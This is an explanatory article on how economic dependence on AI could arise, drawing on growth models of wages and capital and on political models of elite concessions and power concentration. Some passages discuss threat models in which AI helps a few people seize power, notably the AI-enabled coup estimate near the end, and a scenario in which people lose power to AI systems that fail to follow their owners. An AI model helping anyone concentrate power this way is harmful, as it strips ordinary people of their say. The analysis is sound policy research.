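# Human economic dependence on advanced AI: how it could arise and who would hold power

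## What it means to depend economically on AI

People, firms or governments depend economically on artificial intelligence (AI) when they rely on AI systems for income or essential goods and could not give up or replace those systems without heavy losses. Economists ask what people would earn if machines did most of the work, and political theorists ask who could then make demands on whom. Much of the discussion concerns transformative AI, meaning machines able to do essentially all economically valuable work, which some authors call artificial general intelligence (AGI). No such machines exist today, but many firms and public bodies already use AI for part of their work, and the same concepts apply to them.

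### Use and dependence

Depending on something means lacking a good alternative to it, not just using it heavily. An office may buy all its paper from one shop and lose almost nothing if the shop closes, because other shops sell the same paper.

In the classic account by the sociologist Richard Emerson, *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other can provide, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance A could overcome in B if it tried, and set it equal to the dependence of B on A (P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub>). Such power may go unused for years, so a supplier can hold a great deal of it without ever having threatened anyone.

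The economist Albert Hirschman worked out a similar idea for trade between states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, describes its starting point as an "influence effect", in which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners. Hirschman measured a country's exposure by the part of its well-being that its trading partners could take away. Baldwin, in *Interdependence and power*, points out that Hirschman explained the gain from trade in the same words, so the benefit and the vulnerability are the same quantity. Baldwin adds two qualifications that also apply to AI. A country that grows richer through trade comes to depend on trade, but not necessarily on any one partner or product. And dependence can hurt a country even without a complete break in the relationship,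 for example if the terms get worse.

A good can also matter far more than its share of total trade suggests. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) gives the example of nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives during the First World War. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and the British blockade cut Germany off from it. German industry eventually replaced the imports with nitrates made from nitrogen in the air. This kind of dependence can therefore shrink, but only as fast as someone can build an alternative.

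### A worked example

Suppose a firm earns 100 a year with its present AI supplier. It would earn 90 with the next best supplier and 40 with no AI. The firm's exit cost is what it would lose by switching from its present supplier to the best remaining alternative. While the rival supplier exists, the exit cost is 100 − 90 = 10. If the rival disappears, the best alternative is to work without AI, and the exit cost rises to 100 − 40 = 60. The firm uses the same amount of AI and earns the same 100 in both cases, so figures on AI spending would not reflect the higher exit cost.

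The exit cost also limits what the supplier can charge. If the supplier has a rival, it could raise its yearly bill by just under 10 before the firm would be better off leaving, compared with just under 60 if it has none. If the old price already covered the supplier's costs and a normal return, the increase would be what economists call rent, meaning income above the minimum needed to bring about the investment or activity. The owner of an oil field or of a scarce kind of chip can also earn rent in this sense.

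*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that a customer that has adapted its data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one provider faces substantial costs in switching to another. If switching costs the firm 15 in the first year, its exit cost that year is 25 even with a rival available. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies older economic research on switching costs to AI. That research predicts that sellers first invest in winning customers and then "harvest" those who can no longer leave cheaply. If the firm's staff forget how to do the work without AI, its income without AI might fall from 40 to 20.

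| Situation | Income with present supplier | Income with best alternative | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival supplier exists | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| A rival exists, but moving costs 15 in the first year | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| No rival exists | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| No rival exists and staff have lost their old skills | 100 | 20 | 80 |

An exit cost is always specific to a particular event. Two AI models from different companies may run on the same cloud provider or on chips from the same manufacturer, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* also notes. The firm loses 10 if one of the two companies fails, but 60 if the shared cloud provider fails, because then neither model is available.

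The supplier also has something to lose. Emerson defined a power advantage as the difference between the two sides' power over each other. Suppose the supplier would lose 1 by dropping this customer, while the customer would lose 10 if a rival supplier exists and 60 if none does. The supplier's advantage is then 9 with a rival and 59 without one. The subtraction is only a rough guide, since a loss of 60 may ruin a small firm but barely affect a large one.

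*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) measures what each country would lose from a break in trade as a share of its own economic activity. Using a table of trade among 80 economies and 50 industries, it simulates cutting trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries in turn, letting buyers and sellers find what replacements they can. In the median pair, one country's loss is more than four times the other's, and the losses are close to equal in only about one pair in seven. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about one percent or less. The simulation holds prices fixed, so these losses describe a break today, before anyone has had time to build new capacity. The model does not cover AI, but its finding about size is relevant because the same loss in dollars is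 a smaller share of a larger economy. A household in a dispute with a large AI company is therefore in a much weaker position than Canada would be in a dispute with the United States.

### Who depends

Households depend on others for both income and goods, and they can lose access to one while keeping the other. National income is divided between payments for human work and capital income, which goes to the owners of assets such as land, buildings, machines and shares. The labour share, the portion paid for work, has stayed at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). If AI made wages very small, households would have to live on capital income or payments from the state. A family with a large shareholding might have plenty of money but be unable to buy medicine if the AI systems used to produce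 it stopped working. If goods remained available, a family on state benefits might still have no income beyond what the government chose to pay.

Firms depend on AI as an input, sometimes at several levels. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) distinguishes a firm's dependence on a software platform, on a provider of technical infrastructure, and on the AI models it uses to produce its software. The last kind is new. A firm whose own programmers write its code can assign them to move its systems elsewhere, but if AI agents write the code, the firm may need the supplier it wants to leave to carry out the move.

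A government could come to depend on taxes from AI companies for revenue, on AI to process benefit claims, and on automated weapons for defence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments would have little choice about defence, because a force without AI would be outmatched. Complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most countries. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) instead describes digital sovereignty as the practical ability to change suppliers, protect data, audit systems, keep essential services running during a disruption and negotiate access on acceptable terms. Even a state that is strong in one part of the supply chain remains exposed in others. South Korea's memory chip makers, for instance, need imported machinery and chemicals.

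### What they depend on

It also matters whether people depend on the AI systems themselves, on the companies that run them, or on the governments that can give those companies orders.

An organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system that fails or acts in ways nobody intended, but still have no workable way to carry on without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a loss of effective control that leaves formal authority intact, and lists independent fallback systems, people who still know the work, and tested transition procedures as ways to reduce it. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic. They compare AI to the power grid, which no society can shut off without immense harm, and expect reliance to lead to more reliance, since firms need more AI to keep pace with operations that AI already manages. Their argument describes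 a possible mechanism but does not establish how quickly skills would fade or whether firms would pay to maintain a fallback.

AI companies can raise prices, change their terms, drop a product or go bankrupt. Their power rests partly on compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI, which consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's economic power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If machines did most of the work, the owners of compute would control something close to a labour force.

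Governments can restrict what AI companies offer and to whom. The United States did so with an order in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the order led one developer to withdraw two models worldwide. Such orders work through control infrastructure, the technical and legal means of monitoring AI systems and limiting or withdrawing access to them.

A remedy for one of these exposures may not help with another. Having a second supplier protects a firm if the first raises its prices, but not if a government order covers both suppliers or both models share a flaw.

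### The reverse dependence

People have always relied on others for most of what they consume. Someone who lives in a city cannot grow enough food but is fairly secure, because farmers need customers. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, because the buyer has money, usually earned by doing useful work for someone else.

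States have also relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and his co-authors argue that this reliance did much to make states more responsive, because a government that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. They use the term "implicit alignment" for the way institutions serve people because they need people's work and thought. They fear that its erosion would bring "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence step by step without any sudden seizure of power.

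The loss of this reverse dependence matters as much as new dependence on AI because Emerson's measure of power subtracts one side's dependence from the other's. Suppose that an employer would lose 30 if a worker left, and the worker would lose 25. The worker has a small advantage of 5, and either side can turn down bad terms. If a machine can then do the job almost as well, the employer's loss falls to 1, which gives the employer an advantage of 24. This shift of 29 is the same as if the worker's own loss had risen by 29, and it can happen even if the worker has never used AI.

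Economic dependence on AI also weakens the usual defences. Emerson listed four ways in which an unequal relation can become more balanced. The weaker party can come to want less of what the stronger one offers, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party can come to value the relationship more. Or the weaker parties can combine and deny the stronger one its alternatives, as a union does when it calls a strike, but a strike has little force against an employer that can run the plant with machines.

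Most rich countries support children, pensioners and people who are too ill to work, although no employer needs them, so votes, laws, family ties and sympathy must have some influence. Kulveit and his co-authors do not deny this, and they discuss voting and consumer choice as explicit means by which people steer institutions. But those means have only ever operated in societies that also needed most people's work. They write of implicit alignment that "we have never seen its absence", which makes it hard to judge how much the explicit kind could do alone.

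### Early versions of the idea

People worried about depending on machines before computers existed. In an 1863 newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that people were becoming servants of the machines they tended. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early version of the cut-off test, in which humanity would die out within weeks if it lost every machine and the knowledge of how to make more. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate cells while one great Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. Nobody understands the whole Machine, and the people die when it breaks down. Butler and Forster wrote about depending on machines for goods, while the mathematician Norbert Wiener considered income in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He likened the automatic machine to slave labour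 and warned that anyone competing with it would have to accept the economic conditions of a slave. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, whose role in farming shrank and then ended once farmers had tractors. Workers, unlike horses, can own property and vote, but it is still disputed whether this would protect people whose work nobody needed.

### Why the evidence is indirect

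Nobody has observed an economy in which machines do most of the valuable work, so evidence about one has to come from models and history. Growth models derive wages and capital income from stated assumptions about what machines can do. Political and tax models do the same for bargaining power and public revenue. The results hold if the assumptions do, but people usually disagree about the assumptions. The historical evidence comes from states that could do without their people's work or taxes, many of them rich in oil or minerals. But those states still needed human officials and soldiers, and a state with transformative AI might not.

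Other evidence concerns AI as it is now. Market data show how concentrated its supply is. Cases in which users lost access give some idea of how hard it is in practice to give up AI, though only in economies where people still do most of the work. Experiments can test whether people who use AI keep their skills, but only for particular tasks and over limited periods. Analysis of control systems can establish what companies and governments would be able to do with them, but not what they would choose to do. Surveys record what the public wants and what experts expect, though the experts have not seen an economy in which AI does most of the work.

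## Growth models: what people would earn if AI could do all the work

Growth models are sets of equations that describe how an economy turns labour and machines into goods. Economists have used them to work out what people would earn if AI could do every job. In some versions wages rise forever, and in others they fall by more than half while output rises sharply.

Many of these models divide production into tasks. A person or a machine can do the automated tasks, but only a person can do the rest. The models also assume competitive markets, in which a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and the owner of a machine earns what one more machine would add.

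### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, which they measure by how much compute a machine would need to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold, which rises steadily in line with past growth in computing. These tasks are much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching a class, for example, involves recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. The tasks complement each other, so having plenty of one only partly makes up for a lack of another.

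Automation can raise wages because it increases output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds people into fewer tasks, and this lowers wages by reducing how much each worker adds. The table below applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to a simple case in which a machine does as much as a worker in an automated task. It uses their value of 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another.

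| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with 1 machine per worker | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Output per worker with 10 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

With one machine per worker, the wage rises by almost half, then returns to its starting point by the time machines can do half the tasks. With ten machines per worker, it more than quadruples before falling. In the last row, machines can replace workers in every task, so a worker earns the same as a machine no matter how many machines there are.

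Wages can therefore keep rising as long as some tasks need people and investors build machines fast enough. Some work always remains for people unless there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, the automation threshold eventually passes it and wages collapse, no matter how much people save and invest.

But even without a limit, wages can fall if automation proceeds too fast for investment to keep up. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages collapse in the long run if the share of tasks that need people shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, the fastest rate at which the stock of machines can keep growing. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Below 9 percent, faster automation makes wages grow faster.

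Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

- In "business as usual", the share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1 percent a year, and output grows by about 2 percent a year, with wages rising roughly in step.
- In the baseline AGI case, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first but collapse before that date.
- In the aggressive case, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
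- In the last case, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

The starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, which falls by nearly two thirds, to 0.5, in a collapse. In the baseline case, the economy grows by 18 percent a year after the collapse. The simulations do not predict when any of this would happen. The periods of 20 and five years come from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023.

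Whether human tasks have a limit is hard to settle. Korinek and Suh argue that they do, because the human brain has finite computing power. The usual counterargument is that people keep inventing new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. For example, writing prompts for AI systems was a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading and evaluating, all of which people did before.

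In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham reports another doubt, raised by the economist Philip Trammell. High wages give companies a reason to automate the work that still pays well. Korinek and Suh's model leaves out this incentive because its threshold rises at a fixed rate. If the incentive is strong, the hopeful case may not last even if human tasks have no limit.

A society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Reserving enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything, but the economy would lose a growing part of its potential output.

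Korinek and Suh also model an economy with a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, which receives 10 percent of income. Wages then peak after about ten years, even under business as usual, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. The fixed resource makes each additional machine less productive, so investment stops keeping up with automation. This version leaves out other technical progress. Korinek and Suh find that if AI also automated research, the returns to every factor, including wages, could rise.

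### Wages tied to the cost of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough compute, and that the amount of compute grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is what the economy needs to keep growing, which might include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work (called "accessory" in an earlier draft) is the rest, such as crafts or hospitality, and the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it.

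In the long run, AI does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Their wages depend on how much compute their work saves. Suppose a worker's job would take 10 units of compute, and each unit could produce goods worth $6 a day elsewhere. Hiring the worker frees compute worth $60 a day, so no employer would pay more than that. If total compute doubles, the worker still saves 10 units worth $6 each, and the limit stays at $60.

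In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo writes total output as

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is what a unit of compute produces. Today more machines usually make workers more productive, but in this equation compute and labour are added together, so more compute doesn't raise a worker's pay. People in supplementary work earn even less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise companies would automate their jobs too.

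A common objection is that people would still find work even if AI did everything better, because compute used for one job is not available for another. This reasoning relies on comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used to explain trade. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more cheaply, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. Restrepo agrees that people could still work and earn positive wages, but he argues that they could not keep any bottleneck work to themselves. If AI did half of that work and people did the other half, AI's half would keep growing while the human half stood still, so moving some compute into the human half would raise output. Comparative advantage therefore gives people work but not a rising wage. The dispute depends on whether Restrepo's first premise is right, that a finite amount of compute can do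 any kind of work.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn no less than they did before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. If they earned less in the AI economy than in such a zone, moving some of them there would raise total output, and in a competitive economy that move would already have happened. The argument fails, as he acknowledges, if people in the zone also need land, energy or another scarce resource, because they would have to compete with AI companies for it. He expects AI to expand the supply of these resources, which would limit the harm to workers.

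This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two results have different starting points. Restrepo's workers start without any compute, as in the first row of the table above, and the wage in the last row is no lower than in the first. People today are somewhere in the middle rows, where they earn more because machines cannot produce anything without them. To keep that pay in a zone without AI, they would have to bring the machines they work with, but the owners of those machines could earn more elsewhere.

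Pay during the transition also depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if compute is scarce, companies automate gradually, workers have time to move to other work, and total wages rise along the way. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better software, each advance can suddenly cut one group's pay. People whose work AI cannot yet do may earn very high wages until software can do the last of their tasks.

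### A steady wage and a falling share

In both models, wages can hold steady while becoming a tiny part of income. Suppose human work adds 60 to yearly output and compute adds 40, so the labour share is 60 percent. If compute's contribution grows to 4,000 while human work still adds 60, total income is 4,060 and the labour share is about 1.5 percent, although nobody's pay has dropped.

A household with the same mix of income would start with 60 from work and 40 from shares. Losing its shares would cost it 40 at first and 4,000 later, so it would become far more dependent on capital income even though its wage had not fallen. A household without shares would have 60 throughout. It could keep its standard of living only if prices did not rise, and the owners of compute could easily outbid it for land and housing.

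Restrepo's figures suggest how far the labour share could fall. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, based on an estimate from 2023, and that of a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. Together, the world's computers would then match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Capacity would have to grow between about 80,000 and 8 million times to match all 8 billion people. The long-run limit that Restrepo cites is 10<sup>54</sup>, which would make the human part of total capacity negligible. These comparisons assume that a job takes as much computing power as a brain has, and nobody knows whether that is right.

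People may also want some services from other people, even if machines can provide them. Suppose buyers in the example above spend 5 percent of the total income of 4,060 on human-made services. Workers would then earn about 203, more than three times their old pay. A modest preference for human work could thus raise wages a lot, but workers would depend on that preference lasting and on spending by people who own compute.

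Restrepo doubts that this preference would hold up. He imagines an AI system as skilled as the world's best therapists, always available and never tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. In his model, enough compute can always make up for the missing human touch, so pay for such work has a ceiling. Pay would have no ceiling if some buyers wanted a human however good the AI was, as a concertgoer may want a live pianist. Such a preference would contradict his first premise, and only people's behaviour can show which view is right.

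Even today, workers can earn more on average when the labour share falls. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If automation raises output per worker from 100 to 130 and lowers the labour share from 60 to 50 percent, the average wage rises from 60 to 65. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that, for any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labour share. It estimates that the share is above this level in all twelve industrialised countries studied, so a further fall would raise average wages. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share would raise them by about 2.4 percent.

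By their estimate, the falling labour share accounts for about 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which held wages back a little. The US result is more reliable because it draws on 66 years of data, compared with 26 or 27 for the others.

The finding has two limits. It assumes competition, and Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall if the labour share drops because companies use market power to extract rents. It also describes economies in which the labour share is still above half. If the amount of capital is fixed, the wage falls to zero as the labour share does. In the example above, wages hold up at a labour share of 1.5 percent only because there is so much more compute per worker. Autor and Kausik also warn that even where wages rise, the political consequences could be serious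 if workers do not own much of the capital.

### AI as a tool and AI as a worker

AI might also take over most work while a few essential tasks still require people, which would limit growth and keep human labour valuable. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones develop this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In Korinek and Suh's equation, with their elasticity of 0.5, output only doubles if half of all tasks become infinitely productive and the other half stay the same. People who do the unimproved tasks would then be scarce and well paid.

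In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimates how much depends on such bottlenecks by comparing two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive but never works on its own, so the number of people limits growth. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people in both production and research, and companies can add agents by buying compute. Each agent does as much productive work as one to ten people. Sometime between 2026 and 2030, the agents also become able to help create more agents.

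Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's inputs, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Average growth was 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth pull this average up. Median growth was 2.0 percent in Tool World and 4.6 percent in Agent World. Compounded over 20 years, those rates would make Agent World's economy only about 1.7 times as large. In about 2 percent of the runs, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World because it had too little compute and its agents were not very efficient.

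The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of compute can support, then on what share of its output society invests in compute and how good the agents are at research. Because of bottlenecks, growth improved only a little in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but the gains were very large where they made up at least 90 percent.

Sytsma presents Agent World as an upper bound. He assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, that displaced workers find something else to do, and that an agent can fully replace a person. He does not model how income would be distributed. His equations give capital a fixed 35 percent of income and labour the other 65 percent, but labour includes AI agents, whose pay would presumably go to their owners. If agents did nine times as much work as people, human wages would make up only 6.5 percent of income. In an economy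 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, those wages would be about a third of what people would earn in Tool World. People could therefore be poorer in the larger economy unless they owned some of the agents.

In Charles Jones's later work, as Sytsma summarises it, growth stays fairly manageable while human labour remains a bottleneck in AI progress, but explosive growth and loss of human control become possible once AI can multiply its own research effort. Restrepo assumes that compute can eventually do every essential task. Jones and Restrepo disagree about wages only because they disagree about whether any essential task will always need a person.

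### Who would own the capital

If most income went to the owners of machines, people's living standards would depend largely on how much they owned. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more unequal unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a major war intervenes. Rich people save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings.

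Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has always needed workers. If the rich buy more hammers than there are workers to use them, hammers lose value and wages rise, so workers get part of the benefit of saving. Full automation would end this, because machines could swing the hammers themselves. Returns to capital would no longer fall for lack of workers, and small differences in saving would compound over generations. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 10 percent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other spends half of its return, the first will be about ten times as rich as the second after 50 years.

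Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up richest. Ordinary savers might not be able to buy the best investments. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of their essay, points out that fewer companies have sold shares to the public since 2021, and that the data company Databricks raised $4 billion in a single private funding round. Trammell and Patel propose a progressive global tax on capital as a remedy.

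Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that the essay conflates several questions. One is how easily machines can replace workers, which determines what happens to the labour share. But a labour share of zero doesn't determine how wealth is distributed. If everyone owned an equal part of all the machines, everyone would have the same income.

An owner's return also depends on how fast equipment wears out. If a chip costs 100, earns 30 a year and loses 20 of its value every year, the owner gains only 10 a year. Fast wear makes it harder for a family to live off old wealth and slows the growth of fortunes.

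Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns at first because it will be scarce. Once companies have built enough, it would earn the same as any other capital, and early AI investors would lose their advantage. They add that this adjustment could take a long time, and by then early investors might already own a great deal.

Other economists confirm only parts of Trammell and Patel's argument. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, find that automation increases inequality because part of its benefit goes to the owners of capital. But Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, show that even when machines can eventually do nearly all tasks, capital ends up with all the income only if the economy meets a particular condition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people in this debate often leave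 their key assumptions unstated.

The prediction of ever-growing inequality therefore depends not only on full automation but also on the rich saving more than others, or earning more on their savings, for generations. The models also generally assume that owners keep what they own, which for a family living on shares depends on the laws that protect their ownership.

### Countries that live by cheap labour

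Most discussion of these models concerns a single rich economy, but much of the world earns its living by selling labour more cheaply than other countries do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn that AI could undo much of what developing countries have gained from trade over the past half century. New technology tends to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which many poorer countries sell. It also favours a few dominant companies, most of them in rich countries.

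For decades, poor countries have been able to catch up by using low wages to attract factories, then spending the earnings on training workers and building roads and ports. Trammell discusses whether automation could end this kind of growth in Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*. If a machine can do the work for less than the lowest wage, companies have no reason to go where wages are low, and can build near their customers or wherever electricity is cheap.

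Low wages would give workers in poor countries some protection for a while. If a factory worker earns $20 an hour in a rich country and $2 in a poor one, a machine that costs $5 an hour replaces only the worker in the rich country. Once the machine costs $1 an hour, it replaces both. The rich country would probably own many of the machines, while the poor one would lose its export income and might own hardly any.

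Poor countries would also gain something. AI could give them cheap medical advice, teaching and engineering that they lack, and those with scarce minerals could sell them at higher prices. But they would have to pay for imported AI services with something other than labour. A poor country's government cannot tax profits that companies earn and report elsewhere, so Korinek and Stiglitz call for changes in global economic governance to share the benefits more widely.

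## Political models: what happens when institutions no longer need people's work

Growth models usually assume that people keep what they own and that governments go on enforcing the law. Political models address whether this would still hold if companies and governments could do without most people's work. Most are arguments about incentives, and only a few use equations. They can show what follows from an assumption about AI or the people who control it, but not how likely that assumption is to be true.

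These models describe two outcomes. In power concentration, most people lose power to a few, such as the owners of AI companies or the heads of governments. In a loss of power to AI, even those owners and heads of government lose most of their influence. Power concentration can happen when AI does exactly what its owners want, but a loss of power to AI is hard to explain unless the systems at least partly fail to do so.

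### Why the powerful make concessions

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that European elites gave the vote to poorer people, who could then tax them, because refusing risked revolution, which would have been worse for the elites than taxation. Promising to spend more on the poor would not have removed the danger, since the elites could break the promise once the unrest had died down. The vote made the promise believable by giving poorer people a lasting say over taxes.

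Suppose an elite earns 100 a year and meeting the population's demands would cost it 20. If it refuses, there is a 50% chance of strikes or a revolt that would cost it 60. Refusing costs 30 on average, so the elite does better to concede. Now suppose that machines keep the factories running through a strike, so that unrest would cost only 20, and that surveillance cuts the chance of unrest to 10%. Refusing now costs only 2 on average, so the elite has no material reason to concede.

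Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects AI to change both numbers. Elites would have less to fear from strikes and would no longer need a skilled and healthy workforce. AI could also make protest rarer by helping the police find dissidents and keeping people absorbed in virtual worlds. As evidence on surveillance, Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the purchases helped to quell it.

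The same arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt the pessimistic conclusion, because AI that made an elite this secure would probably make it much richer too. If its income rose to 10,000 and unrest would still cost a fifth of that, a one in ten chance of unrest would cost 200 on average, far more than a concession of 20. The elite would gain by refusing only if the chance of unrest were below one in a hundred. People might ask for more than 20 in a richer economy, but the elite could also afford to pay 20 out of sympathy alone. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if revolt becomes almost hopeless and the elite hardly cares about anyone else.

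Carvalho doubts that sympathy would last, since it grows partly out of dealing with other people. A feudal lord ranked far above his peasants, but he needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and custom bound him to them. A family with enough robots could produce its own food, clothing and entertainment and never meet anyone outside its circle. This is a guess, and rich people today do give money to strangers they will never meet, although they grew up in societies where people needed each other.

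### Two routes from economic to political power

Carvalho describes two ways AI could concentrate power, only one of which depends on a few companies controlling the technology. He calls the whole scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

If advanced AI stays expensive to build, a few companies could dominate its supply. Once customers have reorganised their work around AI and leaving would be expensive, those companies could raise their prices and take much of the customers' profit, which economists call the hold-up problem. The companies could also cut off people or firms they disliked, or quietly give them worse service, and victims might struggle to prove that their AI agents had been tampered with. Withdrawing AI from a whole country would have much the same effect as a general strike. Carvalho expects governments to strengthen these companies, because the United States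 and China each want to stay ahead and will offer money, protection and exemptions from regulation.

Much of this power would disappear if anyone could run advanced AI cheaply. Carvalho thought this had become more likely when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, although he was not certain that the leading companies would lose their position. Companies that sell applications built on AI models could still grow very large, as Google and Amazon did using internet infrastructure that other companies had built.

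The other route is the end of mutual dependence, which could happen even if AI were cheap. If every rich family could run its own AI, no company could extort the others, but none of those families would need anybody's work. Competition policy, the remedy Carvalho stresses most, would therefore solve only part of the problem. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot to reduce money's influence over who governs, and urges rich countries outside the United States to build their own AI.

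### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Governments that live on resource income have less reason to invest in their people because they do not depend on taxing people's work. If AI produced most income, companies and governments everywhere would also have less reason to invest in people.

Drago and Laine imagine a large company that can use an AI system 20 percent faster and 10 percent better than any junior employee. The system costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee. In their account, most companies would first stop hiring juniors, then lay off existing staff during the next recession, and later replace managers in the same way. In the last stage, which they call speculative, a board might replace even the chief executive. They call this process "pyramid replacement" and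 add that regulation, unions, high costs or clients' wish to deal with a person could slow it down.

This would also remove the usual way for outsiders to gain wealth and power. A talented person without money can now earn a high salary or start a company because investors need talent. If investors could get equally good work from AI, the people who were rich when it arrived would have few new rivals. Power would be concentrated for generations, without anyone having to break the law.

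The argument is weakest in assuming that institutions that no longer need people will stop caring about them. Losing the incentive to care does not remove laws or elections, and a democratic government that neglected its voters would normally lose office. Drago and Laine accept that institutions matter, since strengthening democracy is one of their remedies. They also want developers to put AI systems in the hands of ordinary people and to make dangerous AI easier to defend against, so that governments have less reason to centralise control over it.

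Spreading AI widely may help less than it seems to. If everyone has the same AI agent, competition pushes the price of an agent's work down to the cost of running the agent. An agent would give its owner bargaining power only if the owner also had something scarce, such as compute, land or knowledge that others lack. Agents could still help people in politics, for example by reading draft laws and warning people of changes that would hurt them.

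### Seizing power with fewer helpers

In an existing democracy, an elite that wants to stop paying taxes has to take power back from the voters. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), the rich stage a coup if it costs them less than the taxes they would avoid. AI could affect the cost of a coup too.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the need for helpers has always protected societies against takeovers. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to carry out decisions, and some of them may refuse. Suppose a plot needs ten officers, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of going along. The chance that all ten agree is about 11 percent. If AI systems can do the work of eight of them, the chance that the remaining two agree is 64 percent.

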